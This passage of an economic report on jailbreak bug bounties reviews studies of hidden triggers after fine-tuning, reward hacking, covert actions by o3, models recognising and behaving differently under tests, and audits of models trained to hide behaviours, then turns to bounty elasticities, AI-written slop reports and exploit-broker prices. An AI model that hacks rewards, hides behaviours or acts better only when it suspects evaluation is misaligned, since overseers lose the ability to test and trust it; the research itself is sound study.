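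Triggers can also form by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws, which made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, as a developer might to repair it. They tested it on eight standard questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like Python code, which resembled the faulty training data.

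Other experiments mixed harmful and harmless examples in a single round of training. The table gives the share of harmful answers in each case.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from the harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
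| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

The treatment in the first row came closest to a repair and removed most of the failure. Afterward, harmful answers were rare even with the cue, though GPT-4o had given none before the faulty training. Mixing removed much less of the failure but looked nearly as good on ordinary questions, so a developer could not tell from those questions which treatment had worked.

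The cues were also hard to guess. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler under a system prompt about playing unexpected characters. The prompt was meant to keep the model from doing so otherwise. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the training prompt, they did so almost every time, and they often did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

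These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the models gave harmful answers without an attacker's encouragement, so the results can't be used to estimate how often jailbreak repairs fail. They do suggest testing a repaired model in contexts that resemble the original failure. A finder's report can describe that context exactly, whereas a tester who doesn't know the harmful training data would have to guess the cue.

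Anthropic's experiment came closer to commercial practice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, known as reward hacking, and began to misbehave in other ways too. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but, as Dubiński and colleagues recount, up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

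If the Welsh repair behaved like that, it would appear to avoid all the damage in the developer's chat tests but might avoid as little as 30% of it in agent work. The comparison is loose because Anthropic measured the model's own misconduct, not its resistance to an attacker. The researchers also found the remaining misbehaviour by running agent tests, so a developer that varied the setting of its tests could have detected this suppression.

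They had more success with a method aimed at the cause. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad. But this method can leave a hidden trigger of its own, as a version of it did in the Hitler experiment. Dubiński and colleagues found smaller effects when a model learned from answers it had written itself.

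### When a model suspects a test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in a varied set of tests. But the model often reasoned that it was being evaluated. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it believed it was not.

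The rate in real use is therefore probably higher than 0.4%, by an unknown amount, though the training may have removed most of the problem. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests. It was also about a model's own covert actions, which a jailbreak repair doesn't address.

Other evidence on the effect of suspicion is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its suspicion that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave when tempted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on open models in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most a small effect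 on the answers.

Models' ability to recognise tests is less in doubt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

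A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six open models on an honesty benchmark and found no sign that the models suspected a test at least 93.9% of the time. Making tests realistic can also make them harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that four models could not reliably tell from real use.

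A model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer that counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported from the same institute's testing that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

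For jailbreaks, Donnelly and colleagues collected more informative figures on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. This table shows how often the model wrote in its reasoning that a request might be an evaluation.

| Prompts | Share of responses voicing suspicion |
|---|---|
| SG-Bench harmful requests, plain | 13.0% |
| SG-Bench harmful requests inside jailbreaks | 29.5% |
| StrongREJECT harmful requests, plain | 7.5% |
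| StrongREJECT harmful requests inside a jailbreak | 6.5% |
| Conversations with real chatbot users | 9.5% |

On the first set of requests, jailbreaks made the model more than twice as suspicious that it was being tested. This could help the developer, because an attacker's jailbreak looks much like a tester's, and a model that refuses more often when it suspects a test should also refuse some real attacks that it mistakes for tests. The distortion is probably larger for failures that occur during ordinary-looking work, such as the Welsh exercise in the middle of a long tutoring session.

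### What ordinary repairs leave behind

None of these experiments measured how often a jailbreak repair merely hides the failure. Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary safety training can be shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses the argument that such training often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability instead of removing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's safety behaviour depended disproportionately on the first few words of its answer, so forcing the model to begin by agreeing could weaken its refusal. This finding applies only to the models and attacks tested.

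A model may keep the ability to produce a harmful output after the cause of the failure has been removed. The chatbot will always be able to write a convincing message from a bank, because banks want it to write their messages. The Welsh repair hides the failure without removing its cause only if the model still treats every language exercise as harmless.

For more specialised knowledge, a developer can sometimes remove the ability itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes small models whose developers had filtered material about biological threats out of the original training data. These models still resisted efforts to restore the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training. But filtering the data means building a new model, so a developer is unlikely to do it in response to one report.

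### The price of false confidence

A fix that only hides a failure does harm if the developer relaxes other precautions because of it. Let *s* be the chance that the fix only hides the failure, *G* the damage that a genuine fix would avoid, and *X* the extra damage that follows from false confidence. If a fix that hides the failure avoids no damage, because fraudsters soon discover what still works, the expected benefit is

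(1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × *X*.

The ceiling on the bounty is this amount minus *H*, the cost of checking the report and making the repair.

In the running example, *G* is about $127,000, which is the $354,000 left after regression multiplied by the 36% coverage against 20 tries. Now suppose that the developer trusts the fix and stops reviewing accounts that use language exercises heavily. If the failure is still there, dropping the review adds $200,000 of damage. With a 30% chance that the fix only hides the failure, the expected benefit is

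0.7 × $127,000 − 0.3 × $200,000 ≈ $29,000.

Checking and repair cost $30,000, so the ceiling on the bounty is slightly below zero.

The result depends heavily on two numbers that no developer knows well. The table gives the expected benefit before the $30,000 cost.

| Chance that the fix only hides the failure | No extra damage | $200,000 of extra damage | $500,000 of extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
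| 10% | $114,000 | $94,000 | $64,000 |
| 20% | $102,000 | $62,000 | $2,000 |
| 30% | $89,000 | $29,000 | −$61,000 |
| 40% | $76,000 | −$4,000 | −$124,000 |

The benefit turns negative when *s* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *X*), which is about 39% if the extra damage is $200,000. Including the $30,000 cost lowers the threshold to just under 30%.

A negative result is a reason to distrust the fix, but the developer should still want the report. The extra damage comes from the developer's decision to drop the account review. If it installs the same fix and keeps the review, *X* is zero and the benefit is $89,000, or $59,000 after the cost of checking and repair. Keeping the review also costs money, but it is worth paying up to $60,000, the expected loss from dropping it (30% of $200,000). The developer could also restrict language exercises to verified customers, which is worth $380,000 in the earlier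 example no matter how badly retraining works.

The finder has no say in this, so subtracting *X* from the reward would penalize the finder for the developer's overconfidence and give finders less reason to report the failures that are hardest to repair.

### Evidence of the cause

A report that explains why a failure occurs can make it easier to tell a genuine fix from one that hides the failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations of a model's behaviour should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The paper is about methods that examine a model's internal workings, but a finder can meet the same standards with access only to the chatbot.

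The finder of the Welsh trick could start by testing matched prompts. Suppose the model refuses to write the fraudulent message in English, refuses an ordinary request for it in Welsh, and complies when the Welsh request is framed as an exercise. The likely cause is then the exercise framing rather than the language. If so, the trick should also work in Basque, in a fill-in-the-gaps exercise, and halfway through a long tutoring session. The finder can list these predictions and the exact settings in the report, and the developer can check them before and after the repair.

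Such predictions are valuable because a fix that only hides the failure is less likely than a genuine fix to pass tests on the predicted cases. Ordinary held-out tests leave *s* at 30% if both kinds of fix pass them equally often. But if a genuine fix has a 95% chance of passing the predicted cases and a fix that only hides the failure has a 40% chance, a pass is evidence that the fix is genuine. The chance that a fix is genuine and passes is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the chance that it only hides the failure and passes is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A pass therefore lowers *s* to 0.12/0.785, or about 15%. This raises the expected benefit from $29,000 to about $77,000, which is a reason to pay extra for a well-supported explanation.

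Current interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, are unreliable for confirming the cause of a failure. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at what each model was hiding. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text and did not look inside the model.

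In *AuditBench*, interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made little difference or lowered it on the others. The investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour. Checking a cause that a finder has already named should be easier, but *AuditBench* didn't test that.

Tools for detecting unspoken suspicion of a test are no better. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) when it recognised a test, while keeping the suspicion out of its written reasoning, so that they could check the tools against a known answer. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each of three types of tool had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. On one set, none did clearly better than guessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026)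 adds that success on behaviours planted by researchers may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally, as most jailbreaks do.

Outside finders usually can't use interpretability tools on commercial models. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to models' internals to counter the models' awareness of being tested, including awareness they don't express. Even with that access, a developer would do better to rely on whether a finder's predictions hold on the repaired model, and to use interpretability tools to suggest more cases to try.

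## How finders respond to higher rewards

A developer that knows what a report is worth still has to estimate how many more reports a higher reward would bring. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% higher reward brings 2% more reports. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for jailbreaks, so the best evidence comes from software bug bounties.

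### Google's increase of July 2024

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, after barely changing them since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to study what happened next. They counted distinct security bugs instead of reports, most of which don't lead to a bug, and left out bugs found through grants or invited events.

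Between January 2023 and December 2024, 487 finders reported 957 such bugs to the main programme and to a Cloud programme that split off from it in October 2024. The researchers compared these with reports to two Google programmes whose posted rewards hadn't changed, one covering abuse of Google's products and the other its open-source software. Those two programmes received 367 bugs from 199 finders.

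After the increase, the main programme and its Cloud offshoot received 12.9 more bugs a month (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0), or about 50 instead of 37. The response was far stronger in two smaller groups, top-tier bugs (those affecting Google's most sensitive web domains) and high-merit reports (those Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good).

| Bugs | Rise in number per month | Rise in average payment | Elasticity | 95% interval |
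|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 35% | about 170% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High-merit reports | 278% | 128% | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Top tier | 900% | 124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The elasticity of 7.24 is based on only 26 bugs. Finders reported six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the rewards rose (0.33 a month) and 20 in the six months after (3.33 a month). Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a jump, so it is fairly certain that the elasticity is positive, but its size is uncertain. If finders had reported nine top-tier bugs in the first period instead of six, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards, so some of the jump could be relabelling if reviewers applied the new categories only to later bugs.

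The result also depends on how one measures importance. The elasticity was only 0.26 for bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity. Severity describes the attack, but Google had based its increase partly on the tier of the product under attack.

The comparison programmes give another reason to doubt the measured elasticity. Their average payment rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although Google had not changed their posted rewards. Average payments evidently depend a good deal on which bugs happen to be reported. The same must be true of the main programme, where a shift towards better-paid bugs would raise the average payment and so lower the measured elasticity. The comparison programmes also received 11% more bugs, although that rise could have been due to chance. If the main programme would have received 11% more bugs even without higher rewards, its elasticity would be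 about 0.14.

The launch of a separate Cloud programme three months after the increase may have attracted finders by itself. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, about half of the total, the overall rise disappeared, but the rises in top-tier bugs and high-merit reports remained. A large grant also drew some of the best finders away from the main programme in December, which could also explain why the other bugs showed no overall rise. The evidence that higher rewards brought more bugs overall is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they brought more of the bugs Google most wanted.

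### Who found the extra bugs

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had sent Google a report before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the increase, but the drop was no larger than expected from the usual turnover. They found more top-tier bugs and wrote more high-merit reports, so the higher rewards seem to have shifted their effort towards harder targets.

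The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most still never found a valid bug. But a small group of those who joined after the increase were very productive, and newcomers found a larger share of the bugs than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people were more skilled, worked harder because the pay was better, or had moved from other companies' programmes. If they had moved, Google gained finders that other companies lost, and the same increase would achieve less if every company made it at once.

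The study suggests there are two kinds of finder. Incidental finders come across a bug while using a product for something else and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Professional finders earn much of their income from bounties and choose where to search based on what it pays. Most participants are incidental, which would explain why a large increase in rewards barely changed the number of people taking part.

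### The HackerOne estimate

The other main estimate comes from Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for good*, which uses more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne, where Ng worked, from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated how a programme's monthly number of valid reports varied with its average bounty, age and industry, the company's revenue and other factors. Multiplying the bounty by about 2.7, which raises its logarithm by one, was associated with 0.7 to 0.8 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four a month, so the elasticity at the median is about 0.7/4 to 0.8/4, or just under 0.2. Sridhar and Ng put it between 0.1 and 0.2 and conclude that finders work largely for reasons other than money.

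They think this is probably an underestimate, because they could not control for severity. Severe flaws are rarer and earn higher bounties, so a month of mostly severe reports has a high average bounty and few reports, even if finders respond strongly to money. They also corrected for reverse causation only in other variables, such as how fast companies resolve reports, and not in the bounty itself. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, found a similarly weak link in a simpler comparison of HackerOne programmes, where the average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports.

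The low HackerOne figure and the high Google figures are consistent. Google's elasticity for all bugs, 0.21, is almost the same as HackerOne's. Top-tier bugs made up about 1% of the total before the increase, so a tenfold rise in them added three bugs a month to a total of 37. Even a large percentage response among top-tier bugs therefore barely changes the average over all reports. The programmes also pay different amounts. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, which is enough to interest a student building a reputation but unlikely to draw a professional away from other work. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that new finders care least about price and the best finders care most.

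### What an extra report costs

A low elasticity makes each additional report expensive, because the developer also pays the higher reward for the reports it would have received anyway. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports a year at $5,000 each, then doubles the reward. At an elasticity of 0.2, it now receives 120 reports, and its annual bill rises from $500,000 to $1.2 million. The 20 extra reports cost $700,000, or $35,000 each, which is seven times the old reward.

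In general, when a developer doubles its reward and the elasticity is *e*, each extra report costs 2 + 1/*e* times the old reward.

| Elasticity | Reports after doubling the reward | Cost of each extra report, in old rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 7 |
| 0.45 | 145 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 200 | 3 |
| 2.16 | 316 | 2.5 |

A developer that doubled its bounty from $5,000 to $10,000 to get more reports worth $20,000 each would lose $15,000 on each extra report, even though the bounty is only half of what a report is worth. The increase would still be justified for the Welsh report, which is worth about $97,000 after allowing for repeated tries and lost fixes ($127,000 of avoided damage minus $30,000 for checking and repair).

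The developer can do much better by raising only the rewards that finders respond to. Google's monthly spending on top-tier bugs rose from about $2,500 to $55,400, and it received three more of these bugs each month. Each extra bug therefore cost about $17,600. This is only slightly more than the new average payment of $16,600, because Google had received so few top-tier bugs before that it spent little on paying more for bugs it would have received anyway. If the elasticity were 2.20, the bottom of the confidence interval, each extra bug would have cost about $20,000. Both calculations assume that the higher reward caused the whole change and that Google lost nothing when veterans turned away from lesser targets.

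### Falling returns and duplicates

How much one person can find also limits the effect of higher rewards. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Within one programme, the chance that a finder reaches a *k*th bug falls in proportion to *k*^−1.85, while the total reward for *k* bugs rises in proportion to *k*^1.40. Ten bugs therefore earn about 25 times as much in total as one bug, but a finder is about 71 times less likely to reach ten, so the expected payoff is roughly a third as large.

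Across all programmes combined, the chance falls more slowly (*k*^−1.05) and the total reward rises as *k*^1.24, so the expected payoff at ten bugs is about 1.5 times the payoff at one. A finder who keeps moving to new programmes does better than one who stays with the same programme. These figures leave out the time and effort spent searching, and they don't separate people who ran out of ideas from people who lost interest.

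Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries peak in the weeks after a programme launches and then decline, with a programme ten times as old as another receiving about 40% as many a week. Sridhar and Ng also found that older programmes received fewer reports. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme drew reports away from existing ones, but Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger dataset that included private programmes.

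A developer is likely to find more failures by recruiting people who haven't yet searched its product than by paying the same people more. In Maillart and colleagues' data, a programme with twice as many finders had slightly more than twice as many bugs. They attribute this to differences in skill and outlook, which let each newcomer find bugs that earlier finders missed.

More finders also means more duplicates. Oyama and colleagues cite a study by Zrahia and others of one platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many more people began searching for bugs there. Duplicates of valid reports rose disproportionately, which reduced what a finder could expect to earn from good work. In the earlier example, a finder with a one-in-five chance of being paid needed at least $9,000. If duplicates cut that chance to one in ten, the minimum rises to $19,000. So when a higher reward attracts many more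 finders, the added duplicates can offset part of its effect.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper, shows that a company can be worse off under a policy that reduces duplicate reports, and that it should sometimes lower its bounty as the number of cooperative finders grows. Penalizing duplicates also makes honest searching riskier, because finders can't know what others have already reported.

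### Reports written by AI

Higher rewards attract invalid reports as well as valid ones, and AI has made invalid reports very easy to write. In the best-known case, the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the reward money had tempted people to report invented problems, which overloaded it.

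Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried milder remedies first, according to LWN, a Linux news site. A form asking finders to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Banned finders could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Reports then increased even without rewards, which doesn't fit the idea that finders work for money. The project moved its reports to GitHub, regretted it, and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and thought their quality was higher than ever (quoted in *The pressure*, Willison, 2026). In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that nearly all reports showed signs of AI and that 15–16% proved to be real vulnerabilities.

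AI tools improved quickly in the same months, and other open-source projects noticed the same change, so the improvement should not be credited to the end of the bounty alone. But curl's experience shows that the supply of good reports can grow very fast when searching becomes easy, even if the project pays nothing. This growth also leaves curl's volunteers with a heavy workload, because at a 15% success rate they have to check between six and seven reports to find one vulnerability.

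Companies that still pay have had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks in March 2026, and Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April (Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). Google began requiring stronger proof for some open-source reports in March and stopped rewarding certain minor flaws. Some reports contained a made-up way to trigger the flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

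Those rules weren't enough, and from October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of ordinary vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, one of the two comparison programmes in Wang and colleagues' study. Google said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

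### Deposits, caps and demands for proof

Most bounty platforms have tried to discourage bad reports without closing. Oyama and colleagues list the rules they introduced:

- Cantina requires a deposit with each report. It keeps the money if the report is spam and returns it if an honest report is rejected.
- Immunefi limits new finders to one report a day until one of their reports earns money.
- Code4rena sets its limits by a finder's record of valid reports.
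- The Node.js project, which runs its programme on HackerOne, turns away newcomers with no record at all.
- GitHub demands a working demonstration of each flaw.

A deposit deters careless reports by making them lose money on average. Suppose someone can produce reports with AI at no cost, each with a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty. Each report is worth $5 on average, and a $10 deposit turns that into a loss of about $5. But the deposit has to grow with the bounty. For a $50,000 bounty and the same 1% chance, the deposit would have to exceed $500, which many honest finders could not risk, particularly if they don't trust the platform to recognise good faith.

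Requiring proof can also exclude good reports. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys to several programmes and received nothing, because reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have been an attack. Stenberg said in 2025 that even lowering the reward would drive away some highly skilled finders.

Oyama and colleagues added such obstacles to the race model of finders and attackers to see when the obstacles help the company that pays the bounties. In their model, a stricter rule raises the cost of taking part, so some expert finders leave. Attackers never submit reports, so the rule doesn't affect them, and they win more races. The company saves money on bounties and on checking reports but suffers more damage. Whether the savings outweigh the added damage depends on the company's checking burden, which combines the cost of checking a report with the number of reports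 that a given amount of searching produces.

In the paper's main example, shown in the table, a stricter rule reduces the number of expert finders from about 26 to 9. Amounts are in the model's own units, and an exploited flaw costs the company 30.

| Checking burden | Total cost, lenient rule | Total cost, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
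| 0.8 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

The strict rule becomes worthwhile at a burden of about 0.21. If an exploited flaw costs 100 instead of 30, that threshold rises to 0.85, so companies with the most to lose should be slowest to adopt such rules. A platform may not notice the harm, because the finders who remain face fewer rivals, and each one's average success and earnings rise even as attackers do better.

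These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. A company that adjusts its bounty can reduce the number of reports more simply by paying less. In the main example, such a company never gains from the stricter rule.

The model's largest omission is spam, the worthless reports that platforms wrote these rules to stop. It also assumes every report costs the same to check. It therefore can't show whether a given rule is a mistake in practice. Its inputs are illustrative, and the break-even point changes with the attackers' gain.

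Oyama and colleagues derive a check that needs little data. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saves exceeds the loss from one exploited flaw multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a cap saves a developer $100,000 a year in bounties and staff time, and the developer receives two fewer valid severe reports. If an exploited flaw costs $40,000, the extra damage is at most $80,000 and the cap was worthwhile. If it costs $200,000, the extra damage could reach $400,000 and the developer can't tell whether the cap helped. A filter that removes only bad reports would be better, but it is difficult to build one that rarely rejects good reports.

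### Bounty prices in 2026

Google has responded to AI by raising some bounties and cutting others. In spring 2026 it raised its highest Android reward, for taking lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the user, from $1 million to $1.5 million. It also cut the basic reward for memory errors in Chrome to $500, with higher amounts for flaws that attackers can readily reach and exploit. Some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google is favouring types of Android flaw that AI tools find harder to detect, and that it still expects to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

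GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI raised its rewards in November, unlike Google, which cut its Chrome rewards. Both companies now pay extra for reports that prove their claims.

Cheaper searching explains much of this. When an AI agent can find a type of flaw for a few dollars, finders will accept smaller rewards. The most a company should pay also falls, because its own agents may find the flaw first. One of Google's agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications, according to Keverenge. Neither argument applies to attacks that still take an expert weeks to build. For those, the 2024 results suggest that higher rewards bring more reports.

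### Which findings apply to model failures

None of this evidence involves jailbreaks. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* notes that the company handled reports about its AI products within its abuse programme until 2025. That programme was one of the two comparison programmes in the Google study, and its rewards stayed the same, so the study could not measure how finders of AI failures respond to higher rewards.

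Incidental finders of AI failures probably also respond weakly to higher rewards. Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak while using a chatbot needs a simple way to report it and perhaps a small payment, but a reward ten times larger wouldn't make them stumble on more. Searching deliberately for narrow jailbreaks takes little training, and there are so many to find that the organisers of the OLMo event had to withdraw a $50 reward within a day. For these failures, the elasticity of reports could be much higher than 0.2, but the extra reports would be worth very little.

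Google's success with its top tier is the best argument for large rewards for universal jailbreaks, which, like top-tier bugs, take skill and time to find. But a developer shouldn't plan on an elasticity of 7, because that estimate comes from 26 software bugs. It should also expect a smaller response in an invitation-only programme, such as the biology bounties, because much of Google's gain came from productive newcomers who didn't need an invitation. Inviting new people at each round would recover some of that gain.

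Returns to searching should fall at least as strongly for AI models as for software, since a finder has a limited stock of ideas for attacking any one model. Retraining partly restores these returns, because old techniques may work again and new weaknesses may appear. A developer can therefore expect a burst of reports after each major release, as happens in software reward programmes after a launch, and has reason to concentrate its rewards in that period.

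Caps and deposits look less attractive for jailbreaks than for software. A developer can test a reported prompt directly by running it 100 times and having another model judge the answers before any employee reads the report. This reduces the work of checking reports, and in Oyama and colleagues' model, obstacles do more harm than good when there is less of that work. Staff would still have to decide whether a working prompt is new and how much damage it could do.

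The elasticities may already be out of date. Sridhar and Ng's data end in January 2020 and Wang and colleagues' main data in December 2024, when most finders still searched by hand. People searching by hand can't work many more hours when a bounty doubles, but a finder with an automated attacker can buy more computing time whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost. The supply of jailbreak reports could therefore respond to rewards far more than either study found.

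## How exploit brokers price a flaw that may stop working

A finder can turn down the developer's bounty if someone else will pay more. For software flaws, that buyer is often a broker, a firm that resells flaws to customers who want to break into other people's systems. Brokers trade in zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed, and in exploits, the working code that takes advantage of them. A flaw or exploit can become worthless overnight, so a broker's contracts have to settle who bears that risk.

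### What brokers buy, and for whom

Exploit brokers sell mainly to intelligence agencies, armed forces and police, and to the spyware companies that supply them. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about 30 people from governments and the exploit industry for *Crash (exploit) and burn*. She cites Google's finding that companies selling to governments were behind about half of the zero-days it caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024.

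Phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so customers usually want a chain of exploits that gets through all of them. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the highest prices go to chains that work reliably, need no action by the victim and are unlikely to attract attention.

Estimates of the cost of building an exploit vary widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), puts the labour at about $30,000, based on a month of searching and a median of 22 days to write the exploit. That figure leaves out failed searches. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said an exploit for a widely used product can take 6 to 18 months of full-time work. At RAND's figure of $210,000 a year to employ a developer, that would cost $105,000 to $315,000.

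An exploit keeps its value only while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. Every additional user makes discovery more likely, so buyers pay extra for exclusive rights. The best evidence comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) reports that Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one. Another seller quoted $105,000 for a Firefox exploit with exclusive rights and $84,000 without them. Toropov's larger premium suggests he expected to sell each exploit several times.

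The buyer can't check that a sale is exclusive. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, points out that sellers still know the flaw after selling it. Two people may also find the same flaw independently, which DeSombre Bernsen says is becoming more common. A buyer who sees the exploit elsewhere therefore can't tell whether the seller cheated.

Sellers may reveal how an exploit works when they demonstrate it. They also struggle to find buyers and learn the going rate. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a finder might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and middlemen might then resell it until the final customer pays $750,000 to $1 million. A company competing for that finder's report only has to beat the $100,000 the finder would receive.

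### Advertised offers and actual sales

Most published prices are offers. Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a price list, and Crowdfense, based in Dubai, later outbid it. The table shows their top offers for exploits that take full control of a phone remotely. It combines figures from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* and ForkLog's *The zero-day market*.

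| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

The brokers' requirements changed over the years, so the rows don't describe exactly the same product. Still, the top iPhone offer rose 14-fold between 2015 and 2024 and has not risen since. Offers also depend on supply. CERT-EU reports that when offers for Android exploits overtook those for iPhone exploits in 2019, Zerodium's chief executive explained that iPhone exploits had become plentiful while Android had become harder to attack.

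Sellers probably receive much less than the advertised maximum. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) found that brokers typically pay 30–70% of their published offers, which rose about 44% a year. At that rate, a seller would receive between $2.1 million and $4.9 million on a published offer of $7 million.

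The best-documented sales are smaller still:

| Sale | Price |
|---|---|
| Way into one locked iPhone, sold to the FBI by Azimuth Security in 2016 | $900,000 |
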